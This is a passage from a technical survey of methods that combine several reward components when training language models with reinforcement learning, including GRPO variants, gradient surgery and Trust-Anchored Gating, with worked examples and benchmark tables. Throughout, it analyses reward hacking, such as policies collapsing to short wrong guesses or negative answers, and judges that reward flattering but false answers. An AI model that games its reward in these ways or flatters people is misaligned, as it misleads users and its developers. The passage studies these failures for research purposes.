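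### Measuring conflict

A single response shows conflict if one of its component advantages is positive and another is negative. The standardized scores from the group of four look like this:

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −0.87 | Yes |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | Yes |
| C | −0.5 | 0.87 | Yes |
| D | −0.5 | −0.87 | No |

Three of the four responses conflict, a rate of 75%.

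Comparing responses in pairs gives a different figure. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. A pair conflicts if each response is better than the other on at least one component. A conflicts with B and C because A is correct and the other two are short. A, B and C each dominate D. B and C have identical scores, so their pair does not count. Two of the remaining five pairs (40%) conflict.

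Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. A small update that follows one gradient then lowers the other component. Measuring this requires the network, not just the table of scores.

Unrelated components also produce conflict on all these measures. If two components are independent and each is equally likely to be above or below average, they have opposite signs on half of all responses. With three such components, at least two disagree on 75% of responses. The same percentages hold when components rank pairs of responses without ties. Adding a component therefore raises the measured conflict rate even if it is unrelated to the others, and a rate means little without comparing it to the rate expected by chance.

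### Removable conflict and real trade-offs

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) defines the compatibility of two components as the chance that one response satisfies both. If compatibility is above zero, a policy could learn to give such responses every time, and the conflict would disappear. If it is zero, no training method can satisfy both components, and someone has to choose between them.

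No response in the group of four is both correct and short, but this is weak evidence of a real trade-off. If 10% of the policy's responses satisfied both components, 66% of groups of four would still contain none. Only about 0.1% of groups of 64 would, so sampling one prompt many times is a useful test that takes little compute. Even if no sampled response satisfies both components, the trade-off may not be real, because a short correct answer may exist that the policy cannot yet produce.

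An obtuse angle between gradients doesn't prove a real trade-off either, because some small update improves both components unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the earlier example, the correctness gradient (2, 0) and the brevity gradient (−1, 1) were 135 degrees apart, and multiple-gradient descent still found an update that raised both components. The two 8B models whose accuracy fell whenever their responses got shorter may have been closer to a real trade-off.

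### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. Their method, PCGrad, leaves gradients alone if their dot product is zero or positive. Otherwise it projects each one onto the plane perpendicular to the other:

new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / squared length of g₂) × g₂

For the gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 and the squared lengths are 4 and 2. The projections are

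new correctness gradient = (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1)

new brevity gradient = (−1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1)

and they add up to (1, 2). This update raises correctness by 2 and brevity by 1. The plain sum of the original gradients, (1, 1), raises correctness by 2 and leaves brevity unchanged.

The projected update is also longer than the plain sum (2.24 versus 1.41). Scaled to the same length, it raises correctness by 1.26 and brevity by 0.63, for a total of 1.90, compared with 2 for the plain sum. PCGrad thus splits the improvement more evenly, but the total is slightly smaller.

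Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the slope changes quickly. A step then improves the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and worsens the other task more than predicted. Conflict alone is not harmful, in their view, because the average gradient still points in the right direction for the sum. For two convex objectives, they prove that PCGrad reaches either the optimum of the sum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. With more than two objectives, the result depends on the order of the projections, so PCGrad randomizes the order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* argues that PCGrad's convergence is hard to analyse because the method has no clear objective at each step.

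Yu and colleagues reported gains of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning with an optimizer designed to resolve conflict between tasks. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, later found that adding the task losses matched or outperformed such optimizers when training used standard regularization and stabilization. They suggest that many specialized optimizers work partly as regularizers. If so, resolving conflict may not explain the earlier gains.

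*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao et al., 2026) applies the projection to language models and adds a version for unequal priorities. This version leaves the main gradient unchanged and removes only the part of the secondary gradient that opposes it. If correctness is the main component, the combined update in the example is (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1), which raises correctness by 4 and lowers brevity by 1. Protecting progress on the main component can therefore make the secondary one worse.

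ORPG also adjusts gradients that agree, by reducing the longer one's influence on the direction of the update. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B three times on helpfulness and safety. ORPG averaged 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for safety, against 5.17 and 6.44 for GDPO. In separate tests of each part, the adjustment for agreeing gradients accounted for more of the improvement than the projection for conflicting ones. ORPG still needed a separate full gradient for each component.

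### Discarding conflicting responses

Working with scores avoids the extra gradients. In June 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, extended GDPO with a filter:

1. Standardize each component within the group.
2. Discard every response that has both a positive and a negative component advantage. An advantage of zero conflicts with nothing.
3. Add up the weighted advantages of each remaining response.
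4. Multiply them by the fraction of the group that remains.

A softer version replaces the sign test in step 2 with a ratio:

|sum of the weighted advantages| / sum of their absolute values

The ratio is 1 if all the advantages have the same sign and 0 if they cancel exactly. The program keeps responses whose ratio is above a threshold, usually 0.8 or 0.5. When two components have advantages of opposite sign, a threshold of 0.8 keeps a response only if the smaller advantage is less than a ninth the size of the larger.

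Step 4 reduces the update for prompts on which few responses pass the filter. The objective already divides by the full group size, so the fraction of responses that pass is applied twice. A group that keeps half its responses contributes about a quarter as much as one that keeps them all.

In the group of four, both versions discard A, B and C, whose ratios are all 0.27. Only D remains, and its advantage shrinks from −1.37 to −0.34 before the batch step. The policy therefore learns to avoid a long wrong answer, but nothing from the only correct one. More generally, when every component is scored 0 or 1 and varies within the group, the sign test keeps only the responses that satisfy all the components or none.

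GD2PO filters out responses with opposing advantages, and its stated purpose is to stop those advantages from cancelling. The filter changes GDPO's update only when the advantages cancel partly, because a response whose advantages cancel exactly already contributes nothing. When they cancel partly, the filter removes the remaining signal.

Whether a response passes also depends on the other responses in its group. If two more long wrong answers replaced B and C, brevity would no longer vary, and A would pass with an advantage of 1.5. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, measured this effect on a model trained with GD2PO for tool calling. When they kept the responses fixed and enlarged their groups from four to 64, the filter's decision changed for 16% of responses with two reward components and 27% with three. Of the responses that GD2PO discarded during training, 23% and 27%, respectively,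 matched the reference tool calls exactly.

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested GD2PO on tool calling with rewards for correctness and for longer reasoning, and some runs added a third reward for format. The table shows the percentage of correct calls on API-Bank, a tool-calling benchmark, averaged over five runs.

| Model and number of components | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO, signs | GD2PO, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
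| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two | 51.5 | 50.9 | 53.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, two | 61.2 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two | 57.1 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three | 47.8 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, three | 60.4 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three | 56.9 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 62.8 |

The ratio version beat GDPO in every row, but always by less than the standard deviation across its five runs. All methods, including GRPO and GDPO, scored about 1.00 on the reasoning-length reward, so they all removed the conflict in this task.

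In an additional experiment, Liu, Liu and colleagues ranked each group's responses by the ratio and trained one model on the half with less conflict and another on the half with more. The first model reached 61.8% and the second 60.7%, compared with 61.6% for GDPO trained on all the responses. The half with more conflict was therefore less useful for training, but only by about one percentage point.

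Helpfulness and safety conflicted throughout training, while in tool calling some models showed conflict mainly at the start. The average helpfulness and safety scores still tended to rise together, so two components can keep conflicting within groups while both improve. GD2PO had a higher overall average than GDPO, with 5.70 versus 5.60 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.81 versus 5.76 for Llama-3.2-3B. In the three-run comparison by Fang and colleagues, the two methods practically tied, with GD2PO 0.01 lower on helpfulness and 0.02 higher on safety.

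### Learning from pairs

Xu and colleagues published GPDPO in October 2026 to recover some of what the filter discards. A response can have mixed advantages relative to its group and still be clearly better than one particular response. GPDPO keeps GD2PO's filter and adds a second loss:

1. Find every pair in which one response dominates the other.
2. Keep the pairs that include at least one discarded response.
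3. Measure how much each response's average log-probability per token has changed since the policy generated the group.
4. Train the policy to increase this change for the better response relative to the worse one.

The new loss uses responses that passed the filter only as fixed points of comparison, so it changes the probabilities of only the discarded responses. The loss has a weight of 0.1.

In the group of four, the usable pairs are A over D, B over D and C over D. D passed the filter and stays fixed, so the new loss pushes A, B and C upwards equally. The correct answer contributes to the update again, but it gets the same credit as each of the two short wrong answers, as it did under GRPO.

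A count from the training runs shows the same weakness. With two components, the responses discarded under GD2PO appeared in 52,421 dominance pairs. In 56% of these pairs, the responses had the same correctness score and differed only in reasoning length. Only 12% had a response that was better on both components. Most of the recovered pairs therefore taught the model to reason longer, whether or not the answer was right.

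Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with four responses per prompt and tested each on API-Bank's 597 questions. The figures are percentages of correct calls.

| Model and number of components | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, two | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, two | 64.8 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three | 59.8 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, three | 64.2 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |

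GPDPO scored highest in every row, beating the next best method by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Each figure comes from one evaluation of one training run. With 597 questions, sampling error alone is about two points, so no single row establishes an advantage.

The gap is larger in the training rewards. Over the last 50 of 200 steps, the 1.7B model with three components had an average correctness reward of 1.6260 with GPDPO, 1.4242 with GRPO and 1.4035 with GD2PO, on a scale from −3 to 3. GD2PO's reward was slightly below that of plain GRPO, although the same GD2PO set-up scored 2.7 points above GRPO on API-Bank. These results also come from single runs.

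Some evidence suggests that dominance itself matters, not just the extra pairs. When Xu and colleagues ranked pairs by a combined score instead of by dominance, accuracy for the 1.7B model with two components fell from 65.0% to 61.8%. When they required the better response to win on both components, accuracy was 63.5%, even though this left only a small fraction of the pairs.

### Making auxiliary scores follow the main reward

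GD2PO and GPDPO treat all components alike, whereas *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, October 2026) requires the designer to name a main reward for each task. It keeps every auxiliary reward at its chosen weight and changes the auxiliary's scores where they contradict the main reward.

CONCUR first standardizes each auxiliary within the group. It then replaces the results with the closest scores for which no response with a higher main reward gets a lower auxiliary score. To find them, it sorts the responses by main reward and averages neighbours whose auxiliary scores are out of order. For example, four programs might pass different shares of their tests and earn these scores for length:

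| Tests passed | Length score | Standardized | After CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.4 | −0.55 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The second and third programs were out of order, so each gets their average. Length still counts in favour of the better programs but can no longer reverse their order.

CONCUR also gives the same auxiliary score to all responses that earn the maximum main reward, because otherwise the auxiliary score alone would rank them. On mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, length therefore does not affect the ranking of correct answers.

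A variant, CONCUR-A, lifts this rule for auxiliaries that tend to agree with the main reward. Among pairs of passing responses with different main rewards, it takes the share that the auxiliary ranks in the same order as the main reward and subtracts the share that it ranks in the opposite order. It lifts the rule only when the average of this difference since the start of training is more than two standard errors above zero. A right-or-wrong main reward gives no such pairs, because all passing responses score the same, so the rule always stays in force.

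CONCUR assumes that auxiliary rewards are already limited on failing responses, but its projection also works without that limit. In the group of four, it would change the brevity scores to 0.29 for A, B and C and leave D at −0.87. Adding correctness gives A 1.79, B and C −0.21 each, and D −1.37. A, the correct answer, now scores far above the others, whereas GD2PO's filter discarded it.

Leng and colleagues trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. The table gives average scores over 15 benchmarks.

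| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO | CONCUR | CONCUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.7 | 54.3 | 54.1 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 58.4 | 57.4 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 55.3 | 53.9 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 59.4 |

Both versions of CONCUR beat GDPO by more than four points on every model. GD2PO scored below GRPO and GDPO on both Qwen models but above both methods on OLMo, so this independent test does not confirm the consistent advantage reported in the original GD2PO paper.

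Most of CONCUR's gain was in mathematics, where the rule for maximum rewards added at least 6.6 points. The benchmarks measure accuracy and ignore length, and on Qwen3-4B the length score of correct mathematics answers fell during training. CONCUR did better partly because it favoured accuracy over brevity, and a designer who needs short answers might choose differently. Dropping the auxiliary rewards altogether raised mathematics scores by more than seven points on every model but lowered writing scores by more than four, a loss that CONCUR avoided.

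### Agreement on a bad response

These methods give more influence to responses, pairs or gradients on which the components agree. Agreement is poor evidence of quality if the components share an error, as the members of an ensemble can. When a helpfulness model and a safety model both overrate long answers, a long, empty answer gets two positive advantages and passes GD2PO's filter with full credit. It can also dominate a better answer in GPDPO. As Li, Woo and colleagues point out, a policy on the Pareto front of the measured components can still be poor by the standard the designer cares about.

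Filtering for agreement can also remove a necessary penalty. Suppose an answer with an invented citation has advantages of 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.5 for thoroughness and −2 for factual accuracy. Under GDPO the total is −1, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat the answer. GD2PO discards the answer because the signs differ, so the penalty for the invented citation has no effect. The softer version also discards the answer at a threshold of 0.5, since the ratio is 0.33.

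CONCUR relies on the main reward in the same way. For writing, that reward comes from a language model judge, and Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may share preferences with the auxiliary reward model. When a judge from another model family scored the same texts, CONCUR's gains over GDPO were smaller, and on OLMo five of the seven competing methods scored higher than CONCUR.

The helpfulness and safety tests in *GD2PO* have no such outside check. The same two reward models, both trained on one collection of human comparisons, scored the answers during training and in the final evaluation. In one printed example, the request is for pranks to play on a neighbour. The model trained with GDPO gave general advice on keeping pranks safe and harmless, while the one trained with GD2PO advised against pranks altogether and suggested hosting a block party. Liu, Liu and colleagues present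 the second answer as better, but someone looking for a harmless joke could reasonably disagree, and scores from the reward models used in training cannot establish which answer is better.

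## Paying secondary rewards only when the main one is earned

Many composite rewards have one main component, such as correctness, and secondary components, such as brevity, that are worth little without it. A designer can express this priority by giving the secondary components small weights. Gating is stricter because only responses that have earned the main reward can receive a secondary one. It also works in groups where GRPO cancels the weights.

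### Where a small weight has no effect

On hard problems, many groups contain no correct answer, and GRPO's normalization then cancels out a small weight on a secondary component. Suppose a policy answers a prompt four times, all four answers are wrong, and the second and third are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Their mean is 0.05 and their standard deviation is 0.058, so GRPO gives the short answers an advantage of 0.866 and the long ones −0.866. With a weight of 1, the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation are all ten times as large, so the advantages are the same.

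Decoupled normalization preserves the weight here because it applies weights after standardizing. The standardized brevity scores are 0.866 and −0.866, and the weight of 0.1 shrinks them to 0.087 and −0.087.

GDPO's batch step can reverse part of this reduction because it divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and is unrelated to brevity. If correctness varies in half of the groups, the advantage of 0.087 grows to about 0.14. If it varies in a tenth of them, the advantage grows to 0.30. If no group in the batch contains a correct answer, the advantage reaches 1, so the small weight has no effect.

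### A length reward for correct answers only

Liu and colleagues compared smaller weights with gating on DeepSeek-R1-7B. Their conditional length reward gives one point for staying within 4,000 tokens only if the answer is correct. With equal weights, a short correct answer scores 2, a long correct answer scores 1, and any wrong answer scores 0. In the group of four from the opening section, the only correct answer is long, so no response gets the length reward. The advantages therefore depend only on correctness and are 1.5 for the correct answer and −0.5 for each of the others.

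The table gives AIME accuracy and then the share of answers over the length limit, both in percent. Before training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers.

| Length weight | GRPO, ordinary | GDPO, ordinary | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
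| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

With the ordinary length reward, accuracy stayed below its level before training at every weight. With the conditional reward at full weight, GDPO's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose less, and its answers exceeded the length limit more often.

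Gating relaxes the length limit mainly on problems that the policy often gets wrong, because few responses to them can earn the length reward. On the easier MATH benchmark, only 1.4% of GDPO's answers were too long. Gating also weakened the incentive to shorten answers before the policy could solve the problems. Correctness dipped only slightly early in training, then gradually recovered.

Liu and colleagues conclude that weights have a more predictable effect once the length reward is conditional. This holds for GRPO, whose over-long answers increased steadily as the weight fell. But under GDPO, nearly all the increase on AIME came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75, and the longer answers were no more accurate. GDPO's average accuracy over all five benchmarks rose from 70.4% to 71.2% as the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.25, but the paper reports no repeated runs for mathematics, so this difference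 may be due to chance.

A correct answer can still receive a negative advantage under gating. If a group contains two short correct answers, one long correct answer and one wrong answer, the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives the long correct answer an advantage of −0.26. Gating guarantees only that this answer ranks above the wrong one, which gets −1.31.

### Why a plain sum favors the easier reward

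In October 2026, Li and colleagues published *Multi-Reward Hacking*, which analyses how a policy can abandon its main reward even though every component measures something real. Their model has a single prompt and two components that each score 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions, with these chances of each outcome:

| Action | Both rewards | Main only | Secondary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
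| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Secondary-favoring | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Main-favoring | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η is the compatibility of the two components, and ρ is the chance that an attempt at the main reward succeeds when it doesn't earn both.

The theorem covers symmetric combining rules, which give the same total when the two scores are swapped. The total must never fall when a score rises, and one success must give a higher total than none. Both η and ρ must be below 1, groups must contain at least two responses, and every action must start with a nonzero probability. Under these assumptions, GRPO drives the probability of the secondary-favoring action to 1, even if the main-favoring action starts out far more likely. The theorem replaces each random update with its average, so it describes the direction of training but ignores sampling noise.

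The proof has four steps:

1. If the other rewards in a group stay fixed, raising a response's own reward never lowers its advantage.
2. The outcomes of the two actions can be paired so that the secondary-favoring action always earns at least as much, and earns more with probability (1 − η)(1 − ρ).
3. The secondary-favoring action therefore has the higher expected advantage whatever the current policy is.
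4. The idle action dies out first, then the main-favoring one.

If the rewards are simply added, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the secondary-favoring action earns 1.10 on average and the main-favoring action earns 1.01. In a calculation with groups of eight, that small difference was enough for the policy to end up choosing the secondary-favoring action almost every time. The policy started with a 45% chance of the main-favoring action and a 5% chance of the secondary-favoring one. The main-favoring action became more likely at first, but the secondary-favoring one had reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

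Whether this outcome counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer values. If the main component is truly worth 0.9 and the secondary one 0.1, the policy gets a true value of 0.19, while the main-favoring action would have given 0.83. In general, the designer loses whenever ρ times the value of the main component exceeds the value of the secondary one.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the secondary reward is guaranteed. If the action favoring the secondary reward succeeded 80% of the time, the action favoring the main reward succeeded 90% of the time, and no response could earn both, the same equations would select the action favoring the main reward. The model also leaves out any action that reliably earns both rewards, which the equations would select if earning both gave a higher total reward than earning one.

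The theorem extends to Dr. GRPO but not to MO-GRPO, which standardizes each reward separately and so can give different advantages to a success on only the main reward and a success on only the secondary one. In calculations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO could keep the main-favoring action once η exceeded 0.18, but only from some starting policies.

### How small the weight would have to be

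Unequal weights break the symmetry, so Li and colleagues calculated how small the secondary weight must be to lead to the action that favors the main component. The table shows the largest such weight when the main component's weight is 1, no response can earn both rewards, and each group contains eight responses.

| Main success rate ρ | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting 85% main-favoring | GRPO, starting 60% secondary-favoring |
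|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

On easy prompts, almost any reduction in the secondary reward's weight is enough to protect the main component. At ρ = 0.2, even a weight of 0.001 fails under GRPO from both starting policies, because the weight cancels out in groups where no response earns the main reward. Training data usually mix easy and hard prompts, so a single weight may protect the main component on some prompts but not others.

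Dr. GRPO has a safe weight at every success rate because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the group with rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, its advantages are only 0.05 and −0.05. Dropping the division might therefore be an alternative to gating. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so their experiments leave this possibility open.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

Their own remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating or TAG, multiplies the main score by a bonus for the secondary ones:

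reward = m × (1 + λ₁s₁ + … + λₙsₙ) / (1 + λ₁ + … + λₙ)

Here m is the main score, each s is a secondary score, and each λ sets the size of that component's bonus. With one secondary component and λ = 1, a response gets a reward of 0 if it fails on the main component, 0.5 if it succeeds only on that component, and 1 if it succeeds on both.

These values are exactly half the totals from Liu and colleagues' conditional reward with equal weights. Since GRPO cancels a common factor, the two reward functions produce the same advantages. Liu and colleagues had therefore already used this gate, and Li and colleagues add a proof and a procedure for choosing the main component.

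They prove that gating on the main component leads the policy to the action the main reward favors from any starting point and for any positive λ, provided η is below 1 and ρ is above 0. A response that earns only the secondary reward gets the lowest possible total, so its advantage is never positive. In the calculation where plain GRPO reached the wrong action after about 10,000 updates, TAG reached the right one after 395.

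This proof relies on the two actions having the same chance η of earning both rewards. A real shortcut may earn both more often than careful work does. Suppose a bare guess is right 20% of the time and always short, while a full solution is always long. At λ = 1, guesses earn an average reward of 0.2. Full solutions earn 0.5 when they are right, so they must be right more than 40% of the time to beat guessing. On problems too hard for that accuracy, guessing earns a higher average reward despite the gate. Lowering λ to 0.25 reduces the break-even accuracy to 25%.

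### Choosing the main component by policy drift

TAG chooses the main component without requiring the designer to name it. It trains a separate copy of the starting model on each component alone, measures how far each copy has moved from its starting point, and picks the component whose copy moved least. TAG uses the copies only to make this choice, and the full training run starts again from the original model.

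To measure the drift, the program samples text from the trained copy. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the copy's probability to the starting model's, then averages over all tokens to get the reverse KL divergence per token. Li and colleagues reason that a policy usually exploits a reward through behavior the starting model almost never produced, such as answering every problem with the same number. The trained copy produces such text often, but the starting model gives it a very low probability, so the average rises sharply.

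Sampling from the starting model instead would miss most of this change. Suppose 5% of a copy's responses follow a pattern that had a one-in-a-million probability before training. The divergence per response is then at least 0.49 when measured on the copy's own text, but at most 0.05 when measured on the starting model's text.

Li and colleagues trained each copy for 300 steps and measured drift on 256 held-out prompts. Correctness moved the policy least in all eight of their settings, which covered two Qwen3 models and four secondary rewards. The gap was smallest for Qwen3-4B with a reward for negative answers, where the secondary reward moved the policy 2.8 times as far as correctness did. That margin is uncomfortably small, because chance alone may change a measurement by a factor of two. The two correctness runs with this model on mathematics had drifts of 1.01 and 0.52, although they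 used the same reward and published settings.

Small drift also doesn't show that a component is important. If nearly all responses already have the right format, training on format alone hardly changes the policy, and the procedure could select format over correctness as the main reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the designer's true aim. A designer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip the selection procedure and its extra runs. In their experiments, each extra run generated about 7.5% as many responses as the main run.

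### Tests on mathematics and code

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with responses limited to 512 tokens. One secondary reward was given for responses under 200 tokens, and the other for a negative final answer, which is correct on only about 5% of the problems. The table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 test problems for which at least one of four answers is correct.

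| Training reward | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Equal-weight sum, GRPO | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.026 |
| Equal-weight sum, Dr. GRPO | 0.212 | 0.039 | 0.174 | 0.036 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 | 0.202 | 0.040 |
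| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 0.021 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Lagrangian version | 0.222 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.035 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.453 | 0.494 |

When brevity was the secondary reward for Qwen3-4B, every rule in the table that rewarded it without a gate produced responses averaging nine tokens, enough for little more than a bare answer. TAG's responses averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than the 310 with correctness alone. TAG's pass@4 was 5.3 points lower than with correctness alone, and its single-answer accuracy fell slightly more, from 50.3% to 43.8%.

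When the secondary reward was for negative answers, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked on the 4B model but failed on the 1.7B model, which ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time. Lowering the secondary weight from 0.5 to 0.1 on the smaller model delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The smaller model had started with higher accuracy, so the initial number of groups without a correct answer can't explain the difference. The larger model learned correctness faster, and probably left the range where weights cancel before the shortcut of answering negatively became dominant. The two models differed in the same way under a rule that ignored the secondary reward in a random half of the groups, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

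The 512-token limit made the brevity shortcut unusually attractive. The untrained 4B model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer, and only about 5% were correct. After training on the summed rewards, the model's bare guesses were correct 20.7% of the time. Guessing was therefore an improvement at first, but the policy failed to learn to do better.

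The brevity reward lowered accuracy less when the model had more tokens to reason with. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B a limit of 4,096 tokens and rewarded responses under 512 tokens. The model reached 57.9% accuracy with the plain sum of the rewards, 66.3% with TAG and 70.8% with the correctness reward alone. On two Llama models with a 1,024-token limit, the Lagrangian version kept accuracy above 60% with the brevity reward, close to TAG's 65.7% and 62.7%. Both models reached 76.6% with the correctness reward alone.

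The code experiments provide clearer evidence of damage, because summing the rewards made the model worse than before training. With a secondary reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 fell from 0.459 before training to 0.350 with the sum and 0.372 with MO-GRPO. TAG reached 0.595, about the same as correctness alone at 0.593, and its programs ran about 11% faster on average. The test set had only 185 problems, but TAG scored more than 20 percentage points higher than both the sum and MO-GRPO.

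All of these secondary rewards are synthetic, and no designer would deliberately reward negative answers. These rewards make the failure easy to detect, but they don't show how often it happens with the learned style or helpfulness rewards that developers actually combine.

### Short wrong answers under gating

On mathematics, about 37% of Qwen3-4B's responses were also both short and wrong with TAG, compared with about 8% when it was trained on correctness alone. A gate gives no reward for a wrong answer, whether short or long. Once the policy has learned to be brief on problems it can solve, it has little incentive to reason longer on the rest, where guessing can earn more reward than a full solution.

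Changing λ didn't remove the problem. When Li and colleagues varied it from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7B model, between 30% and 45% of responses were short and wrong. Accuracy was fairly insensitive to λ, staying between 25.4% and 28.2%, but it was always below the 31.0% reached by rewarding correctness alone.

### What the baselines leave open

The Lagrangian version required the secondary component to average at least 0.5. When that component rewards negative answers, the policy has to get roughly 45% of problems wrong, because only about 5% have a negative solution. Constraining correctness instead, or setting a higher ceiling on length, would test something different.

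In the brevity runs, once more than half of the responses were short, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty updates. Training then continued on correctness alone, but the policy didn't recover. For Qwen3-4B, single-answer accuracy was 20.6% and pass@4 was 22.2%. The four answers to a problem were therefore nearly always all right or all wrong, which gives GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

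The baselines included none of the dynamic-weight methods from 2026, such as SAW, DVAO, AdaReward or the influence method. Judging by its formula, DVAO wouldn't help in groups with no correct response, because it gives correctness no weight there, as in the earlier three-update example. SAW might do better because it favors components that responses rarely satisfy. But only 1.1% of the untrained 4B model's responses were under 200 tokens, fewer than were correct, so SAW would initially have given brevity about 68% of the weight and shifted towards correctness only as short responses became common. It would take an experiment to find out whether that shift would come in time.

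### When no response earns the main reward

If no response in a group earns the main reward, gating gives them all zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group. This is safer than rewarding short wrong answers, but it makes gating unsuitable for rewards that help the policy reach its first success. For example, if a grading program can read only one layout, the policy needs the format reward to learn that layout before it can earn the correctness reward.

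*GDEPO* trains a model to write mathematical proofs that a program can check. If no proof in a group is valid, the method samples a new group, up to a set number of rounds. If each proof has a 1% chance of being valid and each group has eight proofs, one round finds a valid proof 8% of the time and three rounds find one 21% of the time. When a later round succeeds, the method updates the model several times on that group instead of once.

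*GDEPO* also uses a method related to gating, in which correctness sets the sign of the advantage and secondary rewards set only its size. It rescales the combined secondary score within each group to a value s between 0 and 1. A correct proof receives an advantage of s, and an incorrect one receives −(1 − s). Once the share of correct proofs passes a threshold, *GDEPO* returns to GRPO's usual standardization.

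A correct response therefore never gets a negative advantage while this rule applies, but its advantage can shrink to zero. In the group of four from the opening section, with brevity as the secondary reward, the only correct answer is long and gets 0, as do the two short wrong answers. The long wrong answer gets −1. The rule still favors brevity when every answer is wrong, because it penalizes only the long ones.

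In tests averaged over ten runs, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 27 PutnamBench problems after GRPO training on correctness alone and 24 after GRPO training that added rewards for brevity and low repetition. It solved 31 when trained on the same three rewards with the sign rule. On MathOlympiadBench, the model trained with the sign rule solved 62 problems with outputs averaging 15,632 tokens, compared with 61 problems and 28,693 tokens for the model trained on correctness alone. However, 30% of the training problems for the sign rule were especially hard, compared with 20% for GRPO, so part of the gain may come from the data.

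### Errors in the main reward

Gating prevents the secondary rewards from outweighing the main one, which is harmful when the main one is wrong. Suppose the main reward comes from a judge that approves flattering answers, and the secondary reward measures factual accuracy. A flattering but false answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0 on the secondary, while a plain, true answer scores the reverse. An equal-weight sum leaves them tied, but TAG with λ = 1 gives the flattering answer 0.5 and the true one 0.

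A main reward that wrongly rejects good responses is similarly harmful, because those responses also lose their secondary rewards. The drift measurement may not detect either error. If the starting model already tends to flatter, training it with a judge that rewards flattery will change it very little, and the procedure could select that judge as the main component.

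## Testing a recalibrated reward against fixed weights

A model trained on a judge that approves flattery earns a high reward for flattering, whatever the weights. A rising training reward is therefore weak evidence that recalibration has worked. It is weaker still when the weights move, because the same number then stands for a different mix of components at each step. A sound test has three steps:

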